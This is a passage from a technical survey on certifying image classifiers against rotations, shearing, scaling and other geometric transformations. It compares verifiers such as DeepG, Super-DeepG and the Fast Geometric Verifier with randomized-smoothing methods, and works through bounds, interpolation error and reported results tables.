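Batten and colleagues call an image falsified when the solver finds a "valid counter example". The results for the two-layer network show that some of these counterexamples are not transformed images. The solver decided every image with both kinds of bounds, but with piecewise bounds it certified three more images and falsified three fewer under shearing. Under rotation, it certified one more and falsified one fewer.

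If the network misclassified a real sheared or rotated version of an image, that version would lie inside every sound relaxation, and no sound verifier could certify the image with either kind of bounds. So at least three of the shearing counterexamples and one of the rotation counterexamples exist only in the looser relaxation. Counterexamples under the piecewise bounds may also be images that no transformation produces, since the piecewise relaxation contains such images too.

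The paper does not describe any check against real transformed images. A simple check would be to transform the original image using the solver's parameter value and run the network on the result. If the network misclassifies the result, the failure is real; otherwise the question stays open. Without this check, the increase from 16% to 68% for the six-layer network shows that the solver finished more often, not that the network fails on 68% of the images.

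### How much of the gain came from the verifier

Batten and colleagues also ran their solver with single lines to compare it with DeepG. On MNIST rotations of up to 30° either way, DeepG had certified 87.8%, while the solver certified 90.8% with single lines and 92.9% with piecewise bounds. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the solver and the constant limits on each pixel that they added to its constraints.

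The CIFAR-10 test combined rotation of up to 2° with shearing of up to 2%. The figures were 54.2% for DeepG, 65.0% for single lines with the solver and 66.0% for piecewise bounds. Batten and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the verifier. They say piecewise bounds added only one percentage point over single lines because the test split each parameter range in half, and one line fits a smaller range almost as well as two.

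The comparison with DeepG's 54.2%, which is a share of correctly classified images, has a further problem. Rates of 65.0% and 66.0% can only come from a set of more than 90 images, but this network classifies just 68.5% of images correctly. Batten and colleagues may have counted misclassified images too, or tested a different set. This does not affect the one-point difference between their own two methods.

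### Super-DeepG: a formula in place of the linear program

DeepG first solves a linear program to find the best line below the sampled values of each pixel. Cohen and colleagues replace the program with a formula, starting from the fact that the best line must touch at least one sample. If a line is strictly below every sample, raising it by half the smallest gap keeps it below them all and reduces the average gap, so the original line was not the best.

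Suppose the lower line touches the sample at angle θₚ, so only its slope is unknown. To stay below the other samples, its slope must be at most the smallest slope from the touched sample to any sample on the right, and at least the largest slope to any sample on the left. If θₚ is to the left of the average sampled angle, the largest allowed slope gives the smallest average gap. If θₚ is to the right, the smallest allowed slope does. (The formula printed in the paper mistakenly swaps these two cases.) Super-DeepG tries every sample as the touching point and keeps the valid line with the smallest average gap.

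On the five samples from DeepG's worked example, the slopes from the first sample, at 0.1, to the others are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The smallest, −0.9, gives the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which the linear program also returned. The last sample gives the same line. No valid line touches any of the three middle samples.

With d parameters, at least one best plane touches d + 1 samples, so the program tries every group of d + 1 samples. For a two-parameter translation, 10 samples give 120 groups, while 1,000 samples would give about 166 million. But 10 samples were enough on MNIST rotations with 6° pieces, where Cohen and colleagues saw no major improvement from using more.

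### A fixed mesh in place of the search

DeepG's correction step repeatedly splits whichever part of the piece could still contain the largest violation. Each split depends on the results of earlier ones, so the step runs poorly on a graphics processor. Super-DeepG instead cuts the piece into N equal cells at the start and evaluates them all at once. As in DeepG, the gap between the curve and the line anywhere in a cell is at least the gap at the centre minus L times half the cell's width, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the gap. The smallest of these lower bounds across the cells gives the shift. To match DeepG's tolerance ε, the mesh needs at least L · (piece width) / (2ε) cells. For MNIST rotations, Cohen and colleagues used about 250 cells on a 1° piece with a tolerance of 0.001, and 14,500 on a 6° piece with a tolerance of 0.0001.

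Using a mesh means processing N^d cells for d parameters, including some that DeepG's search would have discarded early. But every pixel and cell goes through the same arithmetic at the same time. The whole computation becomes an extra first layer of the network inside auto_LiRPA, a linear bound propagation library, which then bounds the scores.

### Speed and certified rates

Cohen and colleagues report certified rates as shares of all test images, while Balunović and colleagues report them as shares of correctly classified images. The 87.8% that Balunović and colleagues reported for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 therefore appears in the later paper as 86% for MNIST (86 of 98 correctly classified images) and 65% for CIFAR-10 (65 of 74). The table gives both shares for MNIST rotations of up to 30° either way.

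| Method | Piece width | Certified, of all 100 images | Certified, of the 98 correct ones (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 87.8 | 48.38 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 87.8 | 1.14 |
| Piecewise bounds with VENUS | 6° | 91 | 92.9 | 28.3 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 100 | 210.72 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 100 | 0.40 |

For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10° in either direction, split into 1° pieces, Super-DeepG and DeepG both certified 65% of all images. DeepG took 2,389.70 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG took 7.58 seconds, or 1.90 with only 10 samples.

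These ratios reflect both the new formulas and a change of hardware. Super-DeepG ran on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, while DeepG, which cannot compute its bounds on a graphics processor, ran on a 20-core Xeon. Cohen and colleagues report no test of the two on the same machine, so it is unknown how much of the 526-fold speedup comes from the new formulas. The speedup also depends on the settings. The 0.40-second time is for 10 samples and the coarser tolerance, while the 6° test, with 1,000 samples and the finer tolerance, shows a 42-fold speedup.

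The time for piecewise bounds comes from Batten and colleagues, because Cohen and colleagues could not run the solver. It probably covers only the verifier, since Batten and colleagues report average times as short as 3.7 seconds for 5° rotations on MNIST, while Durand and colleagues needed 87.6 seconds per image on a laptop just to compute such bounds with the same algorithm. The piece width is also uncertain. Batten and colleagues describe ten sub-problems of 3°, which would cover only half of the 60° range, but Cohen and colleagues take them to be 6° wide.

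Super-DeepG also handles a larger network for Tiny ImageNet. The network had no special training for geometric transformations and classifies 59 of the first 100 test images correctly. Super-DeepG certified 18 of the 100 for rotations of up to 5° either way, splitting the range into 0.02° pieces and taking 3.73 seconds per image. It certified 36 for scaling and 48 for shearing, each by up to 2%.

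### Better bounds or smaller pieces

With the rotation range split into 6° pieces, piecewise bounds and a complete solver certified five more MNIST images than single-line bounds and ordinary bound propagation. Keeping the single-line bounds and ordinary bound propagation but cutting the pieces to 1° gained twelve images. Smaller pieces make the pixel curves straighter, and they also narrow the range of values each neuron can take.

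A gap also remains however many lines the verifier uses. In the earlier example, two pixels have values t² and 1 − t², which always sum to 1, and the network's score is that sum minus 0.8. With unlimited lines, the bounds reach each pixel's convex hull. At t = ½ they still allow ¼ for the first pixel and ½ for the second, so the lowest score they allow is −0.05, the same as with single lines. If the verifier instead splits the range at ½, the best single lines on each half keep the sum at 15/16 or more, and the score is at least 0.1375.

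Better bounds might require less computation than finer splitting when several parameters vary together, because the number of pieces multiplies with each added parameter. However, Batten and colleagues tested at most two parameters at once.

### Soundness rests on the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant that is too small can make a bound invalid, whereas poor samples or a coarse mesh only loosen it. If the constant is too small, so is the shift, and the line may cross the curve between two cell centres. The set passed to the verifier would then omit some of the transformed images. The verifier could certify a network that fails on those images, and no later step would reveal the error.

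The constant is also easy to get wrong. In DeepG's worked example, omitting the line's own slope would give a limit of 3.6 per radian instead of 4.5. Durand and colleagues list this kind of omission among their corrections to the piecewise-linear (PWL) code. According to an erratum dated 23 April 2026, they added a missing slope term to the constant and a missing pixel term to the interpolation.

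They also added parameter values that the earlier algorithm had left out when searching for the largest gradient. To bound how fast the source position moves, the algorithm compares its speed at the ends of the angle range and at any angle in between where the speed can peak. Omitting one of these angles can lower the computed maximum but never raise it. For a rotation, the effect would be slight on narrow pieces. If the horizontal speed peaks in the middle of a 6° piece, the speed at the ends is 99.9% of the maximum, compared with about 97% for a 30° piece.

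Another problem is that the algorithm Batten and colleagues print returns the largest violation found at a sampled point without adding the tolerance ε, which DeepG does add. Implemented as printed, it could leave a line too high by up to ε, which they set to 0.01 when comparing the areas of the bounds. The version by Durand and colleagues adds ε.

Super-DeepG may be affected, because Cohen and colleagues reuse the piecewise-linear code's routine for the Lipschitz constant. They do not mention the corrections in their paper, which is dated five days after the erratum. Durand and colleagues worked on their own reimplementation, and neither paper establishes whether the routine in Super-DeepG had the same omissions. Neither paper reports a false certificate. An omission would not necessarily cause one, because the constant is calculated by multiplying the largest image slope by the largest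 source speed, even if the two never occur together, which usually leaves some room for error.

DeepG computes its gradient limits with separate code and certified the same number of images as Super-DeepG in all three rotation tests, which is mildly reassuring. On CIFAR-10 scaling, Super-DeepG certified 75 images and DeepG 69. Tighter bounds would explain the difference, and Cohen and colleagues chose their settings to be at least as precise as DeepG's, but a gradient limit that is too small would also raise the count. Sampling a pixel's curve very finely and comparing its steepest measured slope with the computed limit could reveal such an error, as Durand and colleagues did to check their own limits. A slope above the limit would prove the limit wrong, but if none were found, the proof would still depend on the derivation and the code.

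## Certified geometric training: putting the verifier inside the training loop

Certified training adds a verifier's bounds to the loss that training minimises. The worst loss over a set of images is usually too hard to compute, so training minimises an upper bound that is quick to compute, as *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) explains. DiffAI, which Balunović and colleagues used for two of their networks, does this for pixel balls. Extending it to rotations requires new pixel bounds for every batch of training images, and the existing programs were far too slow to compute them.

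The interval algorithm of Mohapatra and colleagues needed 33 seconds to bound the rotations of one batch of 256 MNIST images. At that speed, one pass through the 60,000 training images would take more than two hours. The Fast Geometric Verifier, which Yang and colleagues built for training, takes 0.003 seconds per batch, and a full training pass takes about 3.5 seconds. The GPU accounts for only part of the gain, since the new algorithm was still 135 times faster when run on a CPU, one image at a time.

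### One grid of weights for every image

Like the method of Singh and colleagues, the Fast Geometric Verifier runs the whole interpolation on intervals, from the source coordinates to the weights. It writes the weights of bilinear interpolation in a form that applies to every original pixel, near or far. If the source is at (u′, v′), the weight of the original pixel at (u, v) is

max(0, 1 − |u′ − u|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − v|).

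For each output pixel, only a few original pixels have a nonzero weight, but their number and positions vary between output pixels. This irregularity had kept earlier programs from running on graphics processors. Yang and colleagues compute the weight for every pairing of an output pixel with an original pixel, using the same arithmetic for all of them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore about 615,000 pairings. The program then discards the zeros, typically more than 99% of the weights, and stores the rest in a list.

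The weights don't depend on the brightness of any pixel, so one list of them serves every image in a batch. For MNIST rotations of up to 30° either way, the verifier needs 240 lists, one per quarter-degree piece, to cover all 10,000 test images. Each image then requires only multiplications and additions. DeepG's lines depend on the image's content, so DeepG must recompute them for every image.

The paper's example scales a 3 × 3 image up or down by at most 2%. The top-left pixel has the value 0.55, its two neighbours have 0.50 and 0.53, and the centre has 0.49. After scaling, the corner's value is a weighted sum of these four, with a weight between 0.96 and 1 for the corner, between 0 and 0.02 for each neighbour, and between 0 and 0.0004 for the centre. Summing the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately gives the interval from 0.53 to 0.57. The true value never exceeds 0.55, because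 the corner's weight falls below 1 whenever its neighbours contribute.

The verifier passes the pixel intervals through the network with the simplest form of bound propagation. This method is very fast but its bounds are loose, and the training is meant to produce networks on which they are tight enough.

### A loss on one small interval at a time

Ideally, the training loss would include the worst-case loss on every piece of the parameter range. With 240 pieces, that would mean 240 bound propagations for each image at every training step. Yang and colleagues instead draw one random parameter value θ from the range for each batch and minimise

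κ · ℓ(f(P(x, θ)), y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(f̂(P(x, [θ − ν, θ + ν])), y).

Here P(x, θ) is the transformed image, y is the correct label and ℓ is the usual classification loss. The first term is the loss on the image transformed by exactly θ. In the second term, f̂ is the worst set of scores that the bounds allow on the interval around θ, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The number κ sets the balance between the terms and falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, while ν grows from zero to its final size.

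Training can use one random interval in place of the whole range because the interval's expected loss is roughly the average over all pieces. Training on small batches of images relies on the same reasoning. On MNIST, the schedule draws about 20,000 angles after warm-up, so intervals half a degree wide cover each part of the 60° range many times. Certification after training checks every piece, so gaps in this coverage could make the network worse without making a certificate false.

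The choice of ν trades accuracy against certifiability. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 2° and shearing of up to 2%, training on intervals as narrow as the certification pieces gave 73.5% accuracy and a certified rate of 45.6%. The wider intervals used in the main experiments gave 70.1% and 51.0%. Widening them much further lowered both figures, to 66.6% and 50.8%. Training for pixel balls involves a similar choice. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes how the SABR method improved both accuracy and certified rate by propagating smaller boxes.

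### Accuracy, certified rate and speed

Yang and colleagues compared their networks with DeepG's, which have the same architectures but were trained with transformed copies of images and PGD attacks. The certified rates in this section are shares of all images tested. DeepG's rates come from 100 images, and those of the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) come from the full test set of 10,000.

| Dataset and transformation | DeepG: accuracy / certified (%) | Seconds per image | FGV: accuracy / certified (%) | Seconds per image |
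|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1 / 86.0 | 19.12 | 99.1 / 94.2 | 0.00045 |
| MNIST, translation ±2 pixels in both directions | 99.1 / 77.0 | 367.82 | 99.2 / 89.8 | 0.0090 |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.3 / 34.0 | 155.24 | 99.1 / 92.6 | 0.0048 |
| MNIST, shearing, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness | 99.2 / 72.0 | 71.72 | 99.1 / 96.3 | 0.024 |
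| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2 / 65.0 | 78.18 | 80.5 / 63.2 | 0.465 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 68.5 / 39.0 | 18.92 | 70.1 / 51.0 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 73.2 / 43.0 | 163.26 | 71.3 / 42.3 | 2.725 |

The speed-ups range from 60 to about 42,600 times, but the faster verifier ran on a graphics processor, handling thousands of images at once, while the slower one ran on an ordinary processor. The two also verified different networks. Even so, no earlier deterministic verifier for geometric transformations had covered a full test set.

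Yang and colleagues conclude that training networks for certification and using a fast, loose verifier is more effective than applying a precise verifier to other networks. For MNIST rotation, that conclusion depended on DeepG's speed, because Super-DeepG later reached 98% on the same network with narrower pieces, which is higher than the 94.2% in the table.

On Tiny ImageNet, certified geometric training came with low accuracy. A seven-layer network reached 26.0% accuracy and a 13.1% certified rate for rotations of up to 5°, 26.1% and 15.2% for scaling by up to 2%, and 27.3% and 18.7% for shearing by up to 2%. A much larger WideResNet did better, with 32.2% and 17.4% for rotation, 33.1% and 21.3% for scaling, and 35.5% and 25.7% for shearing. By comparison, the network that Super-DeepG verified had no special geometric training, yet it has 59% accuracy and certified rates of 18%, 36% and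 48%. The image samples and architectures differ, but the choice of images is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those for scaling and shearing.

### A steering angle instead of a class

Yang and colleagues also trained a network on Udacity's public dataset of driving scenes. The network predicts a steering angle rather than a class label, so the verifier bounds the angle. It computes an interval of possible steering angles for each piece of the rotation range, and the certificate is the smallest interval that contains all of these. The training loss averages the squared errors of the interval's two ends, which pulls both ends towards the correct angle.

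The researchers certified rotations of the image by up to 2° in either direction, splitting that range into 4,000 pieces, and compared three ways of training. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, is a standard remedy for overfitting.

| Training | Average error | Certified error | Average width of certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated copies | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
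| Rotated copies and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified geometric training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

An interval 180° wide is uninformative because it covers every angle from −90° to 90°. The first two networks may still steer consistently on rotated images, but interval bounds are useless for checking whether they do. Certified training made the bounds informative. It also produced a lower ordinary error than training on rotated copies alone, apparently because it reduced overfitting.

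The certified error of 8.05° is the average distance from the correct angle to the lower end or the average distance to the upper end, whichever is larger. If the lower end is farther off in some scenes and the upper end in others, the average worst-case error exceeds 8.05°.

### The same verifier on other networks

In 2026, Cohen and colleagues ran the Fast Geometric Verifier and Super-DeepG on the same networks and the same graphics processor. They started with the networks trained with certified geometric training, using 10,000 test images.

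| Dataset and transformation | Accuracy (%) | Certified, FGV (%) | Seconds per image | Certified, Super-DeepG (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.2 | 94.2 | 0.0020 | 94.3 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 80.5 | 63.2 | 1.04 | 63.1 | 0.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 26.0 | 13.1 | 0.79 | 13.0 | 1.28 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling ±2% | 26.1 | 15.2 | 0.16 | 15.9 | 0.48 |
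| Tiny ImageNet, shearing ±2% | 27.3 | 18.7 | 0.17 | 19.4 | 0.54 |

The researchers adjusted the width of Super-DeepG's pieces until the rates matched, so the informative comparison is between the times. The fast verifier takes less time everywhere except on CIFAR-10.

The next comparison used DeepG's networks and the Tiny ImageNet network without special geometric training, on the first 100 test images. Here the fast verifier's result is the best rate it reached at any piece width, along with the shortest time it took to reach that rate.

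| Dataset and transformation | Accuracy (%) | Certified, FGV (%) | Seconds per image | Certified, Super-DeepG (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98 | 70 | 2.81 | 98 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74 | 23 | 44.40 | 65 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79 | 24 | 2.02 | 75 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 72 | 23 | 7.54 | 69 | 0.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 59 | 10 | about 10 | 18 | 3.73 |
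| Tiny ImageNet, scaling ±2% | 59 | 35 | 12.96 | 36 | 4.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing ±2% | 59 | 47 | 8.96 | 48 | 3.16 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the two verifiers have nearly the same certified rates for scaling and shearing, although the fast one takes about three times as long. For rotation, the fast verifier's certified rate rose from 2% to 10% in the last step before narrower pieces exhausted the processor's memory, so 10% may not be its limit.

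The CIFAR-10 rotation result is harder to explain. Making the pieces ten times narrower raised the time from 44 to 443 seconds per image and left the rate at 23%. Yet interval bounds approach the scores of a single image as a piece shrinks, so in exact arithmetic, sufficiently narrow pieces would let the fast verifier certify every image that Super-DeepG can. Cohen and colleagues do not explain the plateau, but rounding may contribute, since the narrowest pieces were two millionths of a degree wide and single-precision numbers near 10 are about one millionth apart. Networks without certified training can also exceed 23%. Yang and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD and rotated copies, and their verifier certified 38.8% of the full test set at 76.7% accuracy.

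The effect of training is clearer when piece widths are equal. With quarter-degree pieces, the fast verifier certified 94.2% of MNIST images on the network trained for it and none on DeepG's network, which has the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy. Super-DeepG proved that DeepG's network classifies 98 of those 100 images correctly at every angle in the range, so the fast verifier failed because it was mismatched with the network, not because the network is fragile.

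The mismatch also seems to occur in the other direction. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 65% on DeepG's network using 1° pieces, but needed pieces 80 times narrower to certify 63% on the network trained for the fast verifier. One likely reason is that the boxes used to train the second network were so small. For CIFAR-10 rotation, the widest pixel interval in a training image was typically below 0.001, while the PGD training common for CIFAR-10 lets every pixel vary over a range of about 0.016. Training only on the tiny boxes does little to make a network tolerate the wider gaps that Super-DeepG's lines leave on a 1° piece. The small boxes may also be why the second network is more accurate, at 80.5% compared with 71.2% for DeepG's.

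A certified rate therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma describe the same tension in training against small pixel changes, where adversarial training often gives better accuracy and resistance to attacks but leaves networks hard to certify. They note that recent methods get a better balance by combining adversarial training with loose interval bounds.

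### Training a robot against camera movement

In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a verifier into the training of a robot arm's controller. They aimed to limit how much the commanded action changes when a fixed camera shifts by up to 1 millimetre along each axis and turns by up to 1° about each.

Bounds computed through the large image-processing part of the network would be too loose, so the researchers froze that part and used it to reduce each image to 32 numbers. They measured how much those numbers change when the camera moves and built a box of that size around each image's numbers. During training, they propagated the box through the small remaining network and penalised the width of the resulting set of actions.

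The box comes from measurements rather than a proof that covers every camera pose, so the final guarantee is probabilistic. The researchers drew 200 starting situations, each with one random camera pose, recorded the largest change in the action for each, and took the second-largest of the 200 values as the limit. For a new random situation and pose, the change will stay within such a limit with probability at least 99%. Over three training runs, the median limit was 0.111 in the controller's units, compared with 0.191 for ordinary training and 0.138 for PGD training. The robot still completed at least 85% of its attempts to put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer.

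Here too, training produced a network that the verifier could bound more tightly. Huang and colleagues found that, for the network trained on boxes, the computed width was typically 16 times the largest change that an attack could find inside the same box, compared with more than 500 times for networks trained in other ways.

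## Randomized smoothing over transformations and the problem of interpolation error

The verifiers described so far compute bounds through every layer of a network, and for rotations with interpolation, none has scaled beyond the small photographs of Tiny ImageNet. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so it works with networks of almost any size or design. However, it certifies a modified classifier, and its certificates are probabilistic, so each has a small stated chance of being wrong.

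### From a vote to a radius

Smoothing began as a defence against pixel noise. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to rotations and translations. Their smoothed classifier rotates an image by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It runs an ordinary network on every copy and returns the most common label. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. If an attacker first rotates the image by γ, the winner stays the same as long as

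|γ| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The attacker's rotation only moves the centre of the distribution of angles from 0 to γ. In the worst case, the angles the network gets wrong all lie at the end the distribution moves towards, and the winning class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |γ|/σ). With σ = 30°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the vote could be tied at a rotation of about 38°, which is the radius the formula gives.

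Because p_A has to be estimated from samples, the number of samples limits the radius. In one MNIST experiment, Fischer and colleagues used 200 rotated copies with σ = 30°. Even if all 200 copies receive the same label, p_A is only guaranteed to be at least about 0.97, which caps the radius at 57°. The median radius they report equals this cap.

### Two shifts that do not cancel

The formula assumes that rotating by γ and then by β gives the same image as rotating once by γ + β. Interpolation breaks this assumption. For example, in a row of three pixels with black padding, shifting (0, 1, 0) right by half a pixel gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), and shifting the result left by half a pixel gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The two shifts add up to zero, so a single combined shift would have returned (0, 1, 0). The interpolation error is the Euclidean length of the difference, √0.375, or about 0.61.

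Fischer and colleagues tested what happens when interpolation error is ignored. They computed radii for 30 CIFAR-10 images and then tried 100 rotations within each radius. For 14 of the 30 images, at least one rotation changed the vote. The number fell to 10 when they blackened everything outside a central circle and used a network retrained on such images. When they also replaced each pair of rotations with a single rotation by the combined angle, none of the rotations changed the vote, so interpolation was the cause.

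Interpolation also limits what a certificate can prove about an image that someone has already transformed. With a pixel ball, a proof around the received image also covers the original, because the original lies inside that ball. But no shift of (0, 0.5, 0.5) gives back (0, 1, 0), since interpolating these pixels cannot produce a value above 0.5. Fischer and colleagues point out that DeepG also has this limitation. It can certify known test images, which suggests a similar certified rate on new images from the same source, but it cannot certify that a rotated image has the same label as its unseen original.

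### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

Fischer and colleagues handle the error with a second layer of voting. Suppose rotating an image twice and rotating it once give results that never differ by more than a Euclidean distance E. A classifier robust to every pixel change of length up to E then gives both results the same label. They build such a classifier by adding random noise to the pixels of each rotated copy and taking a vote for that copy.

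The network runs once on each noisy copy of each rotated image, so the number of runs is the number of rotations times the number of copies. For MNIST, 200 rotations with 10,000 copies each required 2 million runs, which took about 22 seconds per image. For ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, 50 rotations with 2,500 copies each required 125,000 runs, which took about 100 seconds. Blackening the corners and slightly blurring the image before classification keeps E small.

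The certificate's meaning depends on how E is obtained. The IndivSPT version starts from the received image and computes interval bounds on every original that could have produced it. It proved that the label matched the original's for 81% of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°. On ImageNet, the intervals were so loose that E was around 40, while the pixel vote can handle at most about 2.

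Another version, DistSPT, estimates E from training images and then measures the share of images for which E holds. The table gives its certified rates, as shares of all test images, for rotations of up to 30° in either direction. Restricted ImageNet has only 10 classes. Each certificate also has a sampling error of up to 1%.

| Dataset | Share of images for which E holds (%) | Accuracy of the network (%) | Certified (%) |
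|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 98 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 rotations | 99 | 56 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 rotations | 99 | 56 | 25 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 99 | 78 | 50 |
| ImageNet | 99 | 38 | 6 |
| ImageNet | 75 | 38 | 12 |

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because a bug affected those published at NeurIPS. For both ImageNet datasets, bounding the interpolation error over all angles took too much computation, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among 10 random angles. Formally, those certificates hold only against an attacker who also picks angles at random.

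### Covering the range with pixel balls

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) separates transformations that compose from those that do not. Gaussian blur composes exactly, because the squared radii of two blurs add. Brightness changes compose if one omits clipping to the range from 0 to 1, as *TSS* does. With clipping, a pixel of 0.8 brightened by 0.5 and then darkened by 0.5 ends at 0.5 rather than 0.8. For transformations that compose, a vote over random parameters is enough to certify a prediction. On ImageNet, this method certified 70.0% of all test images for brightness shifts of up to 40%.

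Li and colleagues also treated whole-pixel shifts with mirrored borders as composing, and certified 50.0% of ImageNet images for shifts of up to 100 pixels. Strictly, such shifts compose only if the pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. With mirroring, shifting (a, b, c) to the right gives (a, a, b), and shifting back gives (a, b, b), not the original (a, b, c).

For rotation and scaling, TSS uses evenly spaced parameters instead of random ones. In the case of rotation, it rotates the image by evenly spaced angles from the range. A vote over noisy copies of each rotated image gives a Euclidean radius within which the label cannot change. Let R be the smallest of these radii, and let M be the largest distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one. If M < R, the balls around the samples cover the whole curve of rotated images, and the property holds at every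 angle in the range. Because no image is rotated twice, it doesn't matter that rotations do not compose.

In the one-row image from earlier, the shifted versions are (0, 1 − t, t, 0), and two versions whose values of t differ by d are √2 · d apart. With samples at t = 0, ½ and 1, every shifted version is within √2/4 ≈ 0.35 of a sample, so any R above √2/4 is enough.

For real images, TSS bounds M by placing a finer grid between neighbouring samples, measuring distances at the grid points, and adding an allowance based on a Lipschitz constant. This step is fast because it rotates images without running the network. For CIFAR-10, 556 angles with 200 finer points in each gap took less than 2 seconds.

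Voting takes most of the computation. At 10,000 noisy copies per angle, 556 angles would need 5.6 million runs of the network. TSS avoids many of these runs by moving to the next angle as soon as the radius provably exceeds M, and by stopping work on an image once one angle fails. Certification usually took less than 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

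These are the certified rates as shares of 500 test images, with a sampling error of up to 0.1% per certificate:

| Transformation | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±50° for MNIST and ±30° for the others | 97.4 | 63.6 | 30.4 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 97.2 | 58.8 | 26.4 |

The ImageNet certificates hold against any choice of angle, unlike those of DistSPT, but they come with a large loss of accuracy. The smoothed classifier for rotation labels 46.2% of unrotated images correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network of the same design. Halving the noise raised the accuracy to 55.6% but cut the certified rate to 9.8%.

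The smoothed classifiers were also no harder to fool with these two transformations. Under the strongest attack that Li and colleagues tried, the ordinary ImageNet network classified 37.0% of rotated images correctly and the smoothed one 37.8%. For scaled images, the figures were 49.8% and 36.4%. Smoothing helped more when the attacker could also change the brightness. With rotation and brightness changes combined, the ordinary network classified 21.2% of images correctly and the smoothed one 36.8%.

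### Transformations without a formula

Zoom blur and pixelation have no convenient formula from which to derive a radius or a Lipschitz constant. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate such a transformation. It has the form H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)), where F₁ encodes the parameter θ, F₂ encodes the image x, and H turns the sum into the transformed image. The smoothed classifier adds noise of size σ₁ to the parameter and noise of size σ₂ to the sum inside the network. If F₁ is linear with matrix A, the certified radius is

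R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M\*), with M\* = max √(1/σ₁² + ‖D − A‖²/σ₂²).

Here D measures how fast the encoding of an already transformed image changes with the transformation parameter, and the maximum is over the parameter range. If D always equals A, the encoding changes in proportion to the parameter, the transformation composes, and M\* is 1/σ₁, which gives the original formula. Otherwise, the internal noise compensates for the part that does not compose, but the radius is smaller.

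For zoom blur, GSmooth certified 93.9% of MNIST images, 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 14.2% of images from the 100-class CIFAR-100. For pixelation, the rates were 87.1%, 45.3% and 30.2%. GSmooth certified fewer images than TSS for rotation and scaling. On CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, it certified 65.6%, compared with 70.6% for TSS. For most of the transformations that compose, it matched TSS or did slightly better. For Gaussian blur on CIFAR-10, it certified 67.4%, compared with 63.6% for TSS.

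The radius R applies to the imitation, but Hao and colleagues prove that if the imitation differs from the real transformation by less than ε, the radius for the real transformation is at least R(1 − Cε), where C is a constant that does not depend on the classifier. Using this result requires an ε that is valid at every parameter value in the range, and measuring the error at sampled values does not provide one.

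### Interpolation inside the function

DeepG and the other deterministic methods have no interpolation error to bound, because each transformed image comes from resampling the original once, and the interpolation in that resampling is part of the function they bound.

The resulting certificate covers only the interpolation rule it assumes. Shifting the pixel row (0, 1, 0, 0) right by half a pixel gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) with bilinear interpolation. Rounding to the nearest pixel gives either (0, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 0), each at a Euclidean distance of 0.71 from the bilinear result. Each padding rule also needs its own certificate, even though Yang and colleagues designed their verifier to accept other padding rules.

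Smoothing also depends on the interpolation rule. When Fischer and colleagues switched from bilinear to bicubic interpolation, which fits smoother curves through more pixels, the E needed to cover 99% of CIFAR-10 images doubled from 0.55 to 1.10. With bicubic interpolation, an E of 0.55 covered only 27% of images. TSS can tolerate some mismatch by certifying rotation together with arbitrary small pixel changes. On ImageNet, allowing changes of Euclidean length up to 0.05 lowered the certified rate for rotation and brightness only from 26.8% to 26.6%, but 0.05 is small compared with the 0.71 in the example.

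### Searching the parameter range

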